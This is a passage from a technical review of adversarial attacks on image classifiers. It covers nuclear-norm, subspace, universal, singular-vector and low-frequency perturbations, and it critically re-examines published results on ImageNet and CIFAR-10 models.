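According to the journal version's abstract, structured attacks reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet model to near zero with half the ℓ2 distortion of attacks like PGD. The evidence comes from 4,000 images and a ResNet-50 model trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Both attacks ran for 100 steps.

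| Attack | Accuracy | Average ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0% | 0 |
| Frank–Wolfe, radius 1 | 38.3% | 1.45 |
| Frank–Wolfe, radius 3 | 16.8% | 3.82 |
| Frank–Wolfe, radius 5 | 6.6% | 5.80 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 42.1% | 2.97 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 34.5% | 5.90 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 18.9% | 11.69 |

"Near zero" refers to an accuracy of 6.6%. In a separate test on 1,000 images, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 11.0% at the same radius. "Half" compares 5.80 with 11.69, which is fair, but the table supports a stronger comparison. At almost the same ℓ2 norm, Frank–Wolfe left 6.6% accuracy and PGD left 34.5%.

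But Kazemi and colleagues ran PGD at fixed ℓ∞ radii and measured the ℓ2 norm of the resulting perturbations, rather than searching for the smallest PGD perturbation that fooled the model. At a radius of 4/255, the average ℓ2 norm was 97% of the largest that the ℓ∞ budget allows. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* observes that PGD tends to finish near or on the boundary of its allowed set. PGD's sign step changes every pixel by a similar amount, even where the gradient is almost zero, which wastes ℓ2 norm if the gradient is concentrated in parts of the image.

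Kazemi and colleagues did not compare the nuclear attack with PGD or AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of about 5.8 on the same model. To first order, a perturbation proportional to the gradient increases the loss at least as much as any other perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm. They did run ℓ2 attacks on a different ImageNet model, one trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and the nuclear attack had no advantage on it. At radius 1, which permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.73 if the limit applies to each channel, the nuclear attack left 54.2% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 53.7% with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0. At radius 1.5, the nuclear attack left 57.9%. Accuracy should not rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so either the search failed or the table has an error.

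The ImageNet perturbations also seem to be specific to the model. Across pairs of standard ImageNet models, only 12% to 18% of the perturbations that Kazemi and colleagues computed on one model fooled the other.

### Blur and visibility

Kazemi and colleagues describe the effect of large nuclear-norm perturbations as blur, and note that the changes vary gradually from pixel to pixel, whereas PGD's are abrupt. Low rank alone doesn't explain this, because a one-pixel checkerboard also has rank one. One likely reason is that PGD under an ℓ∞ budget keeps only the signs of the gradient, so its perturbation often jumps between the two extremes from one pixel to the next. Another is that the gradient's leading singular layer picks up patterns shared by many rows and columns, while much of the pixel-level noise cancels out, which fits what Cho and colleagues found for face portraits. The attack adds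 a soft pattern to the image, whereas true blur averages neighbouring pixels and removes detail.

Kazemi and colleagues set the visibility limits informally, without a study of human viewers. They judged CIFAR-10 images unchanged to the eye at radius 1 and put the threshold for ImageNet at radius 10. By this standard, people would miss the changes to ImageNet images at radius 5 but would notice the changes that gave 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3.

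They also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. On ImageNet, successful nuclear attacks at radius 5 scored 0.98, compared with 0.96 for PGD at 4/255, which had a slightly larger ℓ2 norm. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the nuclear attack at radius 1 scored 0.973 and AutoAttack at 8/255 scored 0.982. The AutoAttack score is probably too high, because the average seems to include images that AutoAttack left unchanged. AutoAttack fooled the model on about a third of the images, and its average ℓ2 norm in that test was only 0.54, about a third of the usual value for its budget. Counting only the changed images would lower its score to about 0.94. This is decent evidence that nuclear-norm perturbations disturb local structure less, although SSIM penalises smooth changes less than other changes.

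Kazemi and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that their attack concentrates on important regions. They base it on the finding that PGD changed 11 times as many ImageNet pixels as the nuclear attack at radius 1. But at that radius, the typical change in a 224×224 channel is at most 1/224, or about 1.1/255. Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels would erase many of the changes, so the count may mostly reflect how faint the perturbation is. According to the preprint, nuclear-norm attacks change nearly all pixels.

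### What an ℓp certificate still covers

A robustness certificate proves that a model's prediction stays the same for every perturbation within some norm ball. Kazemi and colleagues argue that certificates for ℓp balls may mean little when the attacker faces a different limit. How far this is true depends on the norm and can be worked out from simple bounds.

In a single channel, the ℓ2 norm never exceeds the nuclear norm, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 rules out every attack in the nuclear ball of radius 0.5. Any larger nuclear ball contains perturbations outside the certificate, because the two norms are equal for rank-one perturbations. The certificate still covers many perturbations with larger nuclear norms, up to 2.83 for a 32×32 perturbation with 32 equal singular values. For colour images, the result depends on how the nuclear norm combines the channels.

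| Nuclear limit ρ for three channels | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Nuclear radius that an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over channels | ρ | 0.50 |
| Separate limit for each channel | √3ρ | 0.29 |
| Average over channels | 3ρ | 0.17 |

The attacks used nuclear radii of 1 and more, but ℓ∞ certificates cover much smaller ones. A nuclear ball of radius ρ allows a single pixel to change by ρ, so a certificate for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 covers a nuclear radius of only about 0.03 when each channel has a separate limit. The preprint mentions MNIST certificates for ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, which cover a nuclear radius of 0.1.

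Kazemi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models with ℓ2 certificates from randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. For a ResNet-18 model, the certificate guaranteed 52.3% accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.25, but the attack at nuclear radius 0.25 reduced accuracy to 48.7%. This would contradict the certificate if the attack's ℓ2 norm were also limited to 0.25, but with a separate nuclear norm limit for each channel, it could reach 0.43. Accuracy under attack stayed above the 39.9% certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5, so the results are consistent with a valid certificate.

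## How attack strength depends on the dimension of a fixed subspace

An attacker who uses a fixed subspace V combines the same patterns for every image. If the attacker picks V at random, the attack's strength depends almost entirely on V's dimension. If V aligns with the model's gradients, a few dimensions can make a stronger attack than thousands of random ones.

### The scaling law for random subspaces

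A linear model with two classes assigns an input x the score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, whose sign gives the class. An attacker with a budget of ε in the ℓp norm can change the score by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖w‖_q = (Σᵢ |wᵢ|^q)^(1/q). So q is 2 for an ℓ2 budget and 1 for an ℓ∞ budget.

Now suppose the attacker can change only k of the d pixel values, picked at random. Only the matching entries of w still count. Each term |wᵢ|^q stays in the sum with probability k/d, so on average the sum shrinks to k/d of its original size. After taking the q-th root, the largest possible change in the score is about

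ε · (k/d)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q

The attack succeeds if this is at least |f(x)|. For a given model and set of images, the success rate therefore depends on ε and k only through the product ε(k/d)^(1/q), the effective budget. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues give this derivation in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* The derivation replaces a random sum with its average, which is reasonable when k is large and the gradient isn't dominated by a few pixels.

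An ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, so 10% of them is about 15,000.

| Share of pixel values the attacker can change | Effective ℓ2 budget | Effective ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 10% | 32% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% |

Restricting an attack to some of the pixels weakens it less under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, because an ℓ2 attacker can use the whole budget on the remaining pixels and change each of them more. Under ℓ∞ every pixel has its own cap, so the attacker can't compensate for the excluded pixels by changing the others more.

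The ℓ2 column holds for any uniformly random subspace, but the ℓ∞ column holds only for sets of pixels. A random pattern of +1s and −1s spans a single dimension but uses the full ℓ∞ budget at every pixel. Against a gradient that looks like Gaussian noise, it keeps on average 1/√d of the full strength, or about 1/388 on ImageNet, compared with 1/150,528 for a single random pixel. The ℓ∞ formula would therefore be inaccurate for low-frequency subspaces, whose patterns also cover the whole image.

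### Tests on three datasets

Godfrey and colleagues tested the law on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They drew a new subspace for every image, nearly always by choosing at random which pixel values the attack could change, and ran 16 steps of PGD. For MNIST under ℓ2 they also drew uniformly random subspaces, with similar results. The ImageNet test used 10,000 images, eight budgets and eight values of k.

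Plotting the attack's success rate against ε gives a separate curve for each subspace dimension k, with smaller subspaces needing larger budgets. Plotting it against ε(k/d)^(1/q) instead makes the curves almost coincide, on all three datasets and under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Some of that agreement is automatic. The success rate includes images that the model got wrong before the attack, so every ImageNet curve starts near 27%, and every curve levels off once the attack fools the model on nearly every image. But the curves also line up in the steep middle part, where agreement isn't automatic.

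The result depended on tuning PGD carefully. With some standard step sizes, the perturbations never reached the edge of the allowed set, so the attacker was using a smaller budget than ε. The researchers therefore scaled the step size with the budget and, under ℓ∞, also adjusted it for k.

They also report that success drops markedly only when k/d falls below about 10%. That threshold is less general than the scaling law, because it depends on how far the budget exceeds what the model can withstand. All three models were standard. Robust models are closer to linear around the data, so the law should hold for them at least as well, but the usual budgets exceed what they can withstand by much less. Cutting the effective budget to 32% of its original size would probably reduce success far more against a robust model.

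### The exception under an ℓ1 budget

The reasoning behind the formula fails for p = 1. The best ℓ1 attack on a linear model changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, so the restricted attack's relative strength depends on how the largest |wᵢ| among the k available entries compares with the largest among all d. The formula would imply that the dimension doesn't matter, because q is infinite and the factor (k/d)^(1/q) equals 1.

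Godfrey and colleagues estimated that ratio by assuming the entries of w are normally distributed. On ImageNet, their formula gives about 89% for a tenth of the pixel values and 76% for a hundredth, a much smaller loss than under ℓ2. On MNIST, the unscaled curves came together when k was a large share of d. Rescaling by the estimated ratio helped for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

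The results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are harder to trust because success fell at the largest budgets, which suggests that the search was failing. A version of PGD that changed one pixel value per step did about as well at small budgets but failed on ImageNet, probably because 16 steps can change at most 16 pixel values. Large ℓ1 budgets are also constrained by the range of valid pixel values, and a small subspace has fewer good pixels over which to spread the change.

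### Smallest perturbations and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a classifier's answer becomes about √(d/k) times as long when it is restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. For a linear model, this is because the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace, and projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace leaves about √(k/d) of its length.

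For a nonlinear model, the subspace attack has to move the image √(d/k) times as far as an unrestricted attack, and the boundary may bend away over that distance. The amount it bends grows with the square of the distance, so the theorem requires flatter boundaries for smaller subspaces. The curvature times the distance from the image to the boundary must be at most about 0.2·k/d, where the curvature is the inverse radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary everywhere, on both sides.

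Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction on four standard models covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model. When the perturbations were restricted to a quarter of the dimensions, they were on average within 1% of the predicted length. With a hundredth of the dimensions, they were 4% to 10% longer than predicted. On ImageNet, for example, they were about 10.4 times as long as unrestricted ones, instead of the predicted 10. These results strongly support the law, but the evidence for flat boundaries is more indirect, because the researchers looked only at two-dimensional slices and considered the full curvature too hard to estimate.

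They also tried a non-random subspace, spanned by the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at many sizes and positions, with one dimension for every 228 pixel values. A perturbation in this subspace still made the model classify the image as a pineapple, and the words were invisible in the result. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) instead moves between random noise and worst-case attacks by varying how closely random perturbations cluster around adversarial directions.

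### Gradient alignment and the fooling rate

Random subspaces are only a baseline, and Dohmatob and colleagues derived a bound that applies to any fixed subspace. They consider a model that assigns an image to one of two classes when f(x) is positive. The bound depends on two properties of each image x in that class:

- The margin m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. For a linear model, this is the distance to the boundary.
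- The alignment a(x), the length of the unit gradient's projection onto V. It is 1 if the gradient lies in V and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

The fooling rate of V is the share of these images that a perturbation in V with ℓ2 norm at most ε can move into the other class. For a linear model, the attack works exactly when the margin m(x) is at most a(x)·ε, where a(x) is the alignment. With ε = 0.5, an alignment of 0.1 is enough for margins up to 0.05, and an alignment of 0.8 is enough for margins up to 0.4.

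A nonlinear model needs an allowance for curvature. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and let p be the length of the gradient's projection onto V. Moving a distance s along that projection lowers f by at least

s·p − L·s²/2

When s is at most p/L, the second term cancels at most half of the first. So if ε is at most p/L, the attacker can fool the model on every image with m(x) ≤ a(x)·ε/2. For such budgets, nonlinearity reduces the margin the attacker can overcome by at most a factor of two.

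To turn this into a fooling rate, suppose the alignment is at least α on all but a fraction μ of the images, and the gradient has length at least β on all but a fraction ν. For any ε up to αβ/L, the fooling rate is then at least

(share of images with m(x) ≤ αε/2) − μ − ν

If f is convex and the alignment never exceeds α, the fooling rate is at most the share of images with m(x) ≤ αε. This upper bound differs from the lower bound only by the factor of two and the exceptions.

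Dohmatob and colleagues give another version for networks whose gradient hardly changes near each image. The printed version seems to contain an error, because α drops out of the margin condition when the gradient is constant. The result would then imply that a barely aligned subspace is as effective as the whole pixel space, which is false for a linear model.

### Random subspaces and leading gradient directions

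For a random k-dimensional subspace, the alignment is close to √(k/d), which reproduces the ℓ2 scaling law. In high dimensions, the alignment varies very little from one random subspace to another. For example, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet input has a typical alignment of 0.1. The chance of an alignment below 0.09 is about 0.1%, by the bound that Dohmatob and colleagues use.

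An attacker who has gradients from a sample of images can choose a better subspace. The attacker scales each gradient to a unit vector η and averages the matrices ηηᵀ over the images. The eigenvalues of this average add up to 1. The sum of the k largest, s, is the mean squared alignment of the gradients with the subspace spanned by the k leading eigenvectors, which is the highest possible for any k-dimensional subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, for any α below √s, the alignment is less than α on at most a fraction (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the images.

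If the leading 100 eigenvectors on ImageNet held 80% of the gradient energy, for example, at least 73% of images would have an alignment of 0.5 or more. A random subspace would need about 37,600 dimensions, a quarter of the total, for a typical alignment of 0.5.

The paper calls the averaged matrix a covariance and, in its experiments, subtracts the mean gradient first. The bound still holds, but the subtraction can discard the most useful direction. In a linear model, every gradient is the same, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing, even though the gradient's direction is a perfect attack.

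<br>

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bounds on small two-class problems. On simulated data, they used two-layer networks that were untrained or had only the last layer trained. They also tested a fully trained network that distinguished the digits 0 and 8. The measured fooling rates exceeded the lower bounds in every case. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate of its eigenvector rose quickly with the budget. For larger models, the best evidence comes from attacks that use one perturbation for all images.

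### One perturbation for all images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the model's answer when added to most images. It is more restricted than a one-dimensional subspace, where the attacker can still choose the sign and size for each image. In a linear model with two classes, adding a fixed pattern can push images across the boundary in only one direction. With 1,000 classes this limit matters less, because one pattern can push images of many classes toward the same few labels.

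Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns by going through 10,000 ImageNet images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that fooled the model, then projected the sum back into the budget. With every pixel change capped at 10 out of 255, the patterns changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of new images across six networks. Most of the new labels came from a few classes.

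They also compared perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 on one of these networks, CaffeNet. On the 0–255 scale, this norm corresponds to a typical change of about 5 per pixel value. A random direction fooled the model on 10% of images, a random direction from the span of the leading 100 singular vectors of the images' smallest fooling perturbations on nearly 38%, and the optimised pattern on 85%. The attacker did no optimisation inside the subspace, so the increase from 10% to nearly 38% shows quite directly the value of aligning the subspace with those smallest fooling perturbations.

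The alignment needed is still small. The researchers estimate that a random perturbation must have a norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. By the √d law, the boundary is then about 52 away. In the linear model, a universal pattern of norm 2,000 reaches the boundary with an alignment of only 0.026. This is ten times the typical alignment of a random direction, but the pattern is almost perpendicular to the gradient at each image. An attacker who could tailor the perturbation to each image would need about one fortieth of the norm.

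There are many universal perturbations. Processing the images in different orders produced perturbations whose normalised inner products were at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular to each other. Fine-tuning a network on ten universal perturbations reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed one only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the procedure gave no further improvement.

The curvature of decision boundaries may be part of the explanation, along with gradient alignment. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that universal perturbations also exist when the boundaries near different images curve toward the images along a shared set of directions, and finds such directions in deep networks. A bound based on the gradient at the original image accounts for curvature only as something that can weaken an attack, so it would underestimate attacks that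 curvature helps.

Assuming that images fill their class region evenly leads to a much less realistic prediction. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, for data spread uniformly inside a ball, any direction works as a universal perturbation in high dimensions. For a ball of radius 50,000, roughly the average ℓ2 norm of an ImageNet image on the same scale, the theorem implies that a perturbation of norm 2,000 would push nearly every point out. The measured figure for random directions is 10%, so real images are far from this model.

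### Universal perturbations from singular vectors

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced the image-by-image search with a matrix computation. For a hidden layer of the network, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation v changes those outputs by about J(x)v. The attack looks for the single v that disturbs them most over a small batch of images:

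maximise the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q over the images xⱼ, with ‖v‖_p fixed

Stacking the matrices J(xⱼ) into one tall matrix J turns this into a single problem for J. For p = q = 2, the solution is the leading right singular vector of J. If the layer is the score of a two-class model, each J(x) is a single gradient, and the solution is the leading eigenvector from the previous section, except that longer gradients get more weight.

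The experiments used an ℓ∞ budget and mostly q = 10. Each iteration computes Jv, raises every entry to the ninth power, multiplies by Jᵀ and keeps only the signs. Automatic differentiation computes both products without forming J, which would take about 30 terabytes to store for a batch of 64 images.

With the same cap of 10 out of 255, the best patterns computed from 64 images changed the label on 52% of images for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet-50. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. In the comparison by Khrulkov and Oseledets, the older method reached only about 20% with 128 images. But it reached 78% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images, so the main advantage of singular vectors is that they can be computed from few images.

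A perturbation that disturbs a hidden layer more doesn't always change the network's answer more often, either. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of another but gave a slightly lower fooling rate. Early layers generally worked best. The pattern computed from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that both networks rely on similar edge detectors. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025) adapts the method to find sparse singular vectors, which change only some of the pixels.

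### Recomputing the subspace for each image

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduces RisingAttacK, which uses singular vectors without fixing the subspace in advance. Its task is harder than ordinary misclassification because the attacker chooses the model's top K classes and their order. At each step, the attack approximates the model as linear around the current image, so requiring one class to outscore another becomes a linear constraint on the pixels. The gradients of these constraints form the rows of a matrix. The smallest step that satisfies the constraints lies in the span of those rows, so it is a combination of the matrix's right singular vectors.

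With K = 20, RisingAttacK searches over roughly 100 coefficients at each step instead of 150,528 pixel values. On a standard ResNet-50 with K = 20 and 60 steps, RisingAttacK and the previous best method both succeeded about 83% of the time, but RisingAttacK's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 3.7, versus 10.1 for the older method. On one vision transformer with K = 5, however, RisingAttacK succeeded on 57% of attempts, compared with nearly 100% for the older method.

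RisingAttacK computes new directions for every image and every step, so the relevant gradients always lie in the subspace those directions span, and the alignment is 1. It is therefore not comparable to an attack in a fixed 100-dimensional subspace, even though it uses few directions.

### What carries over to a rank limit

A rank-limited attacker also chooses new patterns for each image, so the dimension law does not apply. The difference is large even for a simple random baseline. Consider rank three in a 32×32 channel under an ℓ2 budget, with a white-noise gradient:

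| What the attacker fixes in advance | Free numbers per channel | Strength kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three random row patterns and three random column patterns | 9 | 9% |
| Three random column patterns only | 96 | 31% |
| Only the rank | 183 | about 55% |

When the row and column patterns are both fixed, or only the column patterns are, the perturbations form a subspace, and √(k/d) gives their strength. When only the rank is fixed, the estimate of their strength comes from the quarter-circle law.

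The alignment bound of Dohmatob and colleagues also holds for perturbations of rank at most r, with a small change. The perturbations in its proof lie along one straight line from the image, and every multiple of a rank-r matrix has rank at most r. The alignment can therefore be replaced with the square root of the share of the gradient's energy in its top r layers. That share is at least r/R for channels of full rank R, so with α = √(r/R) no images are poorly aligned and the bound subtracts nothing for them.

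The ℓ∞ law for random pixels has no counterpart for rank, because even a rank-one perturbation can change every pixel by the full ε.

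## Low-frequency perturbations against standard and adversarially trained models

A low-frequency subspace allows a strong attack only if the model's gradients have much of their energy at low frequencies. This depends on the training images, the architecture and the training method. On CIFAR-10, standard models are most vulnerable at high frequencies and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. In the best available attack measurements on ImageNet, both kinds are vulnerable mainly at low to middle frequencies.

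### The frequency mask

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, confine an attack to chosen frequencies with a mask M. The mask has a one for every cosine pattern the attacker may use and a zero for every other. In each colour channel, the attack transforms the perturbation, applies the mask and transforms back:

FreqMask(δ) = IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(δ))

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and IDCT is the inverse cosine transform. The attacker then raises the loss L(θ, x + FreqMask(δ), y) by following its gradient with respect to δ. The cosine transform preserves lengths and angles, so FreqMask is an orthogonal projection onto the chosen patterns, and the chain rule applies the same projection to the gradient:

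gradient with respect to δ = FreqMask(∇L)

Differentiating through the mask therefore gives the ordinary gradient at the perturbed image with the unwanted frequencies removed. Maiya and colleagues mask the gradient directly, which produces the same direction.

For a linear model under an ℓ2 budget, the masked attack keeps a fraction √s of its full strength, where s is the share of the gradient's energy that the mask lets through. If that energy were spread evenly over all d² frequency components, any mask that let through n² of them would keep n/d of the strength, whichever frequencies they were. Comparing attack strength under masks with equal numbers of components therefore shows which frequencies hold more of the gradient's energy.

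### How sign steps leave the band

Steps under an ℓ2 budget stay in the low-frequency band, but taking signs under an ℓ∞ budget adds other frequencies. For example, in a row of four pixels, the slowest non-constant cosine pattern is proportional to (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92), and its signs are (1, 1, −1, −1). About 85% of the sign pattern's energy is in the slow pattern, and the other 15% is in the fastest one. In a long row, the slow pattern's share is 81%, and the rest is spread over many higher frequencies.

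Real gradients mix many patterns. If the pixel values of the masked gradient roughly follow a normal distribution, 2/π, or about 64%, of the sign pattern's energy lies along the masked gradient. Because the masked gradient is within the band, at most 36% of the energy can fall outside it.

An attacker can apply the mask again after the sign step, but the result may exceed the pixel cap. In the four-pixel example, keeping only the slow pattern gives (1.21, 0.5, −0.5, −1.21), which is 21% over the cap at both ends. Clipping the end values to ±1 puts only about 0.5% of the energy outside the band, so a second mask followed by a clip removes most of the leak.

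Sharma and colleagues mask the perturbation during and after optimisation. Maiya and colleagues keep the plain sign step so that their method stays compatible with AutoAttack. Their ℓ∞ attacks therefore mix frequency bands somewhat, which would tend to make differences between bands look smaller than they are.

### Attacks on the ImageNet defences of 2017

By 2019, several groups had reported good results with low-frequency perturbations, including Guo and colleagues in attacks that only query the model. It was unclear whether the perturbations worked well because the search space was small or because low frequencies in particular were effective. Sharma and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing four masks with the same number of components, n² out of 299² in each channel:

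- The low mask keeps the n×n lowest frequencies.
- The high mask removes a square of low frequencies and keeps the rest.
- The middle mask removes equal numbers of components from the low and high ends.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns of the frequency grid.

They tested n = 256, 128, 64 and 32. At n = 128, each mask keeps 18.3% of the components.

The bands contain equal numbers of components but differ in width. When patterns are ranked by the higher of their two frequencies, the formulas for n = 128 put the low band at 0 to 128, the middle band at about 191 to 230 and the high band at about 270 to 299. The "middle" band therefore consists of fairly fine detail, and only the random mask includes any frequencies between 128 and 191. The comparison can show that the lowest frequencies matter, but it provides little evidence about the range just above them.

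Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, which resembles PGD but takes its direction from accumulated gradients. The method had ranked first among the attacks in a NeurIPS 2017 competition. They ran it on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, or 32/255 when the attacker had to make the model choose a particular wrong class.

The targets were a standard model, an adversarially trained model and the competition's four best defences. Each defence processes the image and then passes it to classifiers that include the adversarially trained model. One uses a learned denoiser, one resizes and pads the image at random, one applies shifts, rotations and similar changes, and one uses median smoothing.

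The low mask beat the other three masks in every setting. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and enlarging it, gave the same trends as the low mask. A small search space alone therefore does not explain the success of low-frequency attacks. The comparison with the unrestricted attack was less one-sided:

| Setting | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted |
|---|---|
| White-box, standard model | weaker |
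| White-box, adversarially trained model, one step | stronger |
| White-box, adversarially trained model, ten steps | slightly weaker |
| White-box, adversarially trained model, ten steps, chosen class | stronger |
| Defence with preprocessing, attack computed without it | much stronger |
| Transfer from other models to defended models | stronger |
| Transfer between standard models | no better |

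The white-box gains must mean that the unrestricted search missed perturbations that would have worked. A single step is a crude search, and ten steps may be too few to reach one chosen class out of 1,000. When the attacker needed only a wrong answer, not a particular one, ten unrestricted steps succeeded consistently. So at this budget, the adversarially trained model resisted quick attacks but had little robustness to a thorough one.

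That explanation does not cover preprocessing and transfer, where the attacker optimises against one system and attacks another. A perturbation can be optimal for the first system and still lose most of its effect on the second. Preprocessing that removes fine detail mainly destroys high-frequency perturbations. For example, according to *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), JPEG compression at quality 50 preserves at least 95% of low-frequency energy but only 56.5% of high-frequency energy. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the competition's winning defence, the learned denoiser, as without it.

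Sharma and colleagues concluded that low-frequency perturbations made the defended models roughly as vulnerable as undefended ones, and that the defences worked only because ordinary perturbations are mostly high-frequency. This is a fair reading of their results, but it applies only to the defences of 2017. The adversarially trained model was trained on single-step perturbations, many computed on other models, whereas later robust models usually train against multi-step attacks on the model being trained.

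### The same test on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with PGD. They used ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on 1,000 images. On this model, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies only weakened the attack.

| Lowest frequencies allowed | Share of dimensions | Attack success rate | New errors, relative to unrestricted | Strength in a random subspace |
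|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (all) | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 24×24 | 56% | 48.1% | 84% | 75% |
| 16×16 | 25% | 46.4% | 80% | 50% |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 58% | 25% |
| 4×4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 33% | 13% |

Perturbations from a standard model hardly transfer, yet they "succeed" on 14.4% of images, so the success rates seem to include the 12.9% that the model misclassifies without any attack. The fourth column subtracts those 12.9 points. The last column gives the values from the √(k/d) law for a random k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions.

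Sharma and colleagues inferred that low-frequency perturbations are a problem only for high-dimensional images, since a 32×32 image lacks a rich range of frequencies. But restricting the frequencies available to a white-box attack that already searches well should weaken it, so the decline doesn't show that low frequencies are unimportant. Running the high, middle and random masks on CIFAR-10 would have been more informative, but they did not do this.

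The low-frequency attack used 16 of 1,024 components per channel and still caused a third as many new errors as the unrestricted attack. As a rough baseline, the random-subspace law implies that an attack restricted to a random subspace of the same size would keep about an eighth of its strength. If new errors grow roughly in proportion to strength, this model is considerably more sensitive to low frequencies than to others.

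The transfer results better support the original inference. Perturbations computed on another adversarially trained model fooled the target on 38.1% of images without a frequency limit and on 20.0% when limited to 4×4 components. On ImageNet, by contrast, the low-frequency mask had improved transfer to defended models. The CIFAR-10 model differed from the ImageNet models in both training method and images, so either could explain the difference.

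### Visibility

With pixel changes capped at 16/255, Sharma and colleagues judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible but could see low-frequency ones with n of 128 or less, though the pictures remained easy to recognise. Both kinds had the same cap, so the ℓ∞ norm did not predict which one people would notice. The ℓ2 norm would not predict this either, because two patterns that change every pixel by the full cap have the same ℓ2 norm, whether they vary slowly or quickly across the image.

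Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations as imperceptible on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. The two judgements are compatible, because Maiya and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 on these datasets, a quarter of the competition's. Both judgements are based on example images rather than tests with a panel of viewers.

This weakens the practical case for the 2019 attack. If the budget limited how visible a perturbation is instead of how much each pixel changes, a low-frequency attacker would have to use a smaller ℓ∞ norm than an unrestricted attacker, and the attack would probably lose some of its advantage over the 2017 defences.

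### How the vulnerable band depends on the dataset

Maiya and colleagues argue that the vulnerable frequency band depends on the dataset, so adversarial perturbations are not high-frequency or low-frequency in general. They attacked standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 models separately in each of 64 frequency bands, and used a frequency-limited version of AutoAttack in 16 wider ranges.

On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were the most successful against the standard model, while low-frequency attacks were the most successful against the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made the models more robust in every band, but the same bands remained more vulnerable than the others.

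They also transformed the gradient of the model's highest class score to the frequency domain and averaged it over the validation images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the gradient's energy from high to low frequencies. On the other two datasets, the standard model's energy was already at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it there further. Results were similar for VGG-16 models, ℓ2 attacks, and models trained on shrunken TinyImageNet and ImageNet images.

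The test with shrunken ImageNet pictures is evidence against Sharma and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10. If the small number of pixels were responsible, shrinking the pictures should have made the models behave more like CIFAR-10 models.

A training experiment by Maiya and colleagues suggests a better explanation. They deleted 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum from the training images, then tested on unmodified images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the components in the highest quarter had little or no effect outside CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier can evidently learn most of what it needs from finer detail, and a standard model that relies on fine detail lets an attacker exploit high frequencies.

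Sharma and colleagues found that adversarial training barely reduced vulnerability at low frequencies, whereas Maiya and colleagues found an improvement across the whole spectrum on ImageNet. Differences in training method probably explain much of this conflict. The robust ImageNet model of Maiya and colleagues was trained on repeatedly updated perturbations, through a variant of PGD training that requires less computation. The perturbation budgets also differed by a factor of four, and a model trained at 4/255 could easily fail at 16/255.

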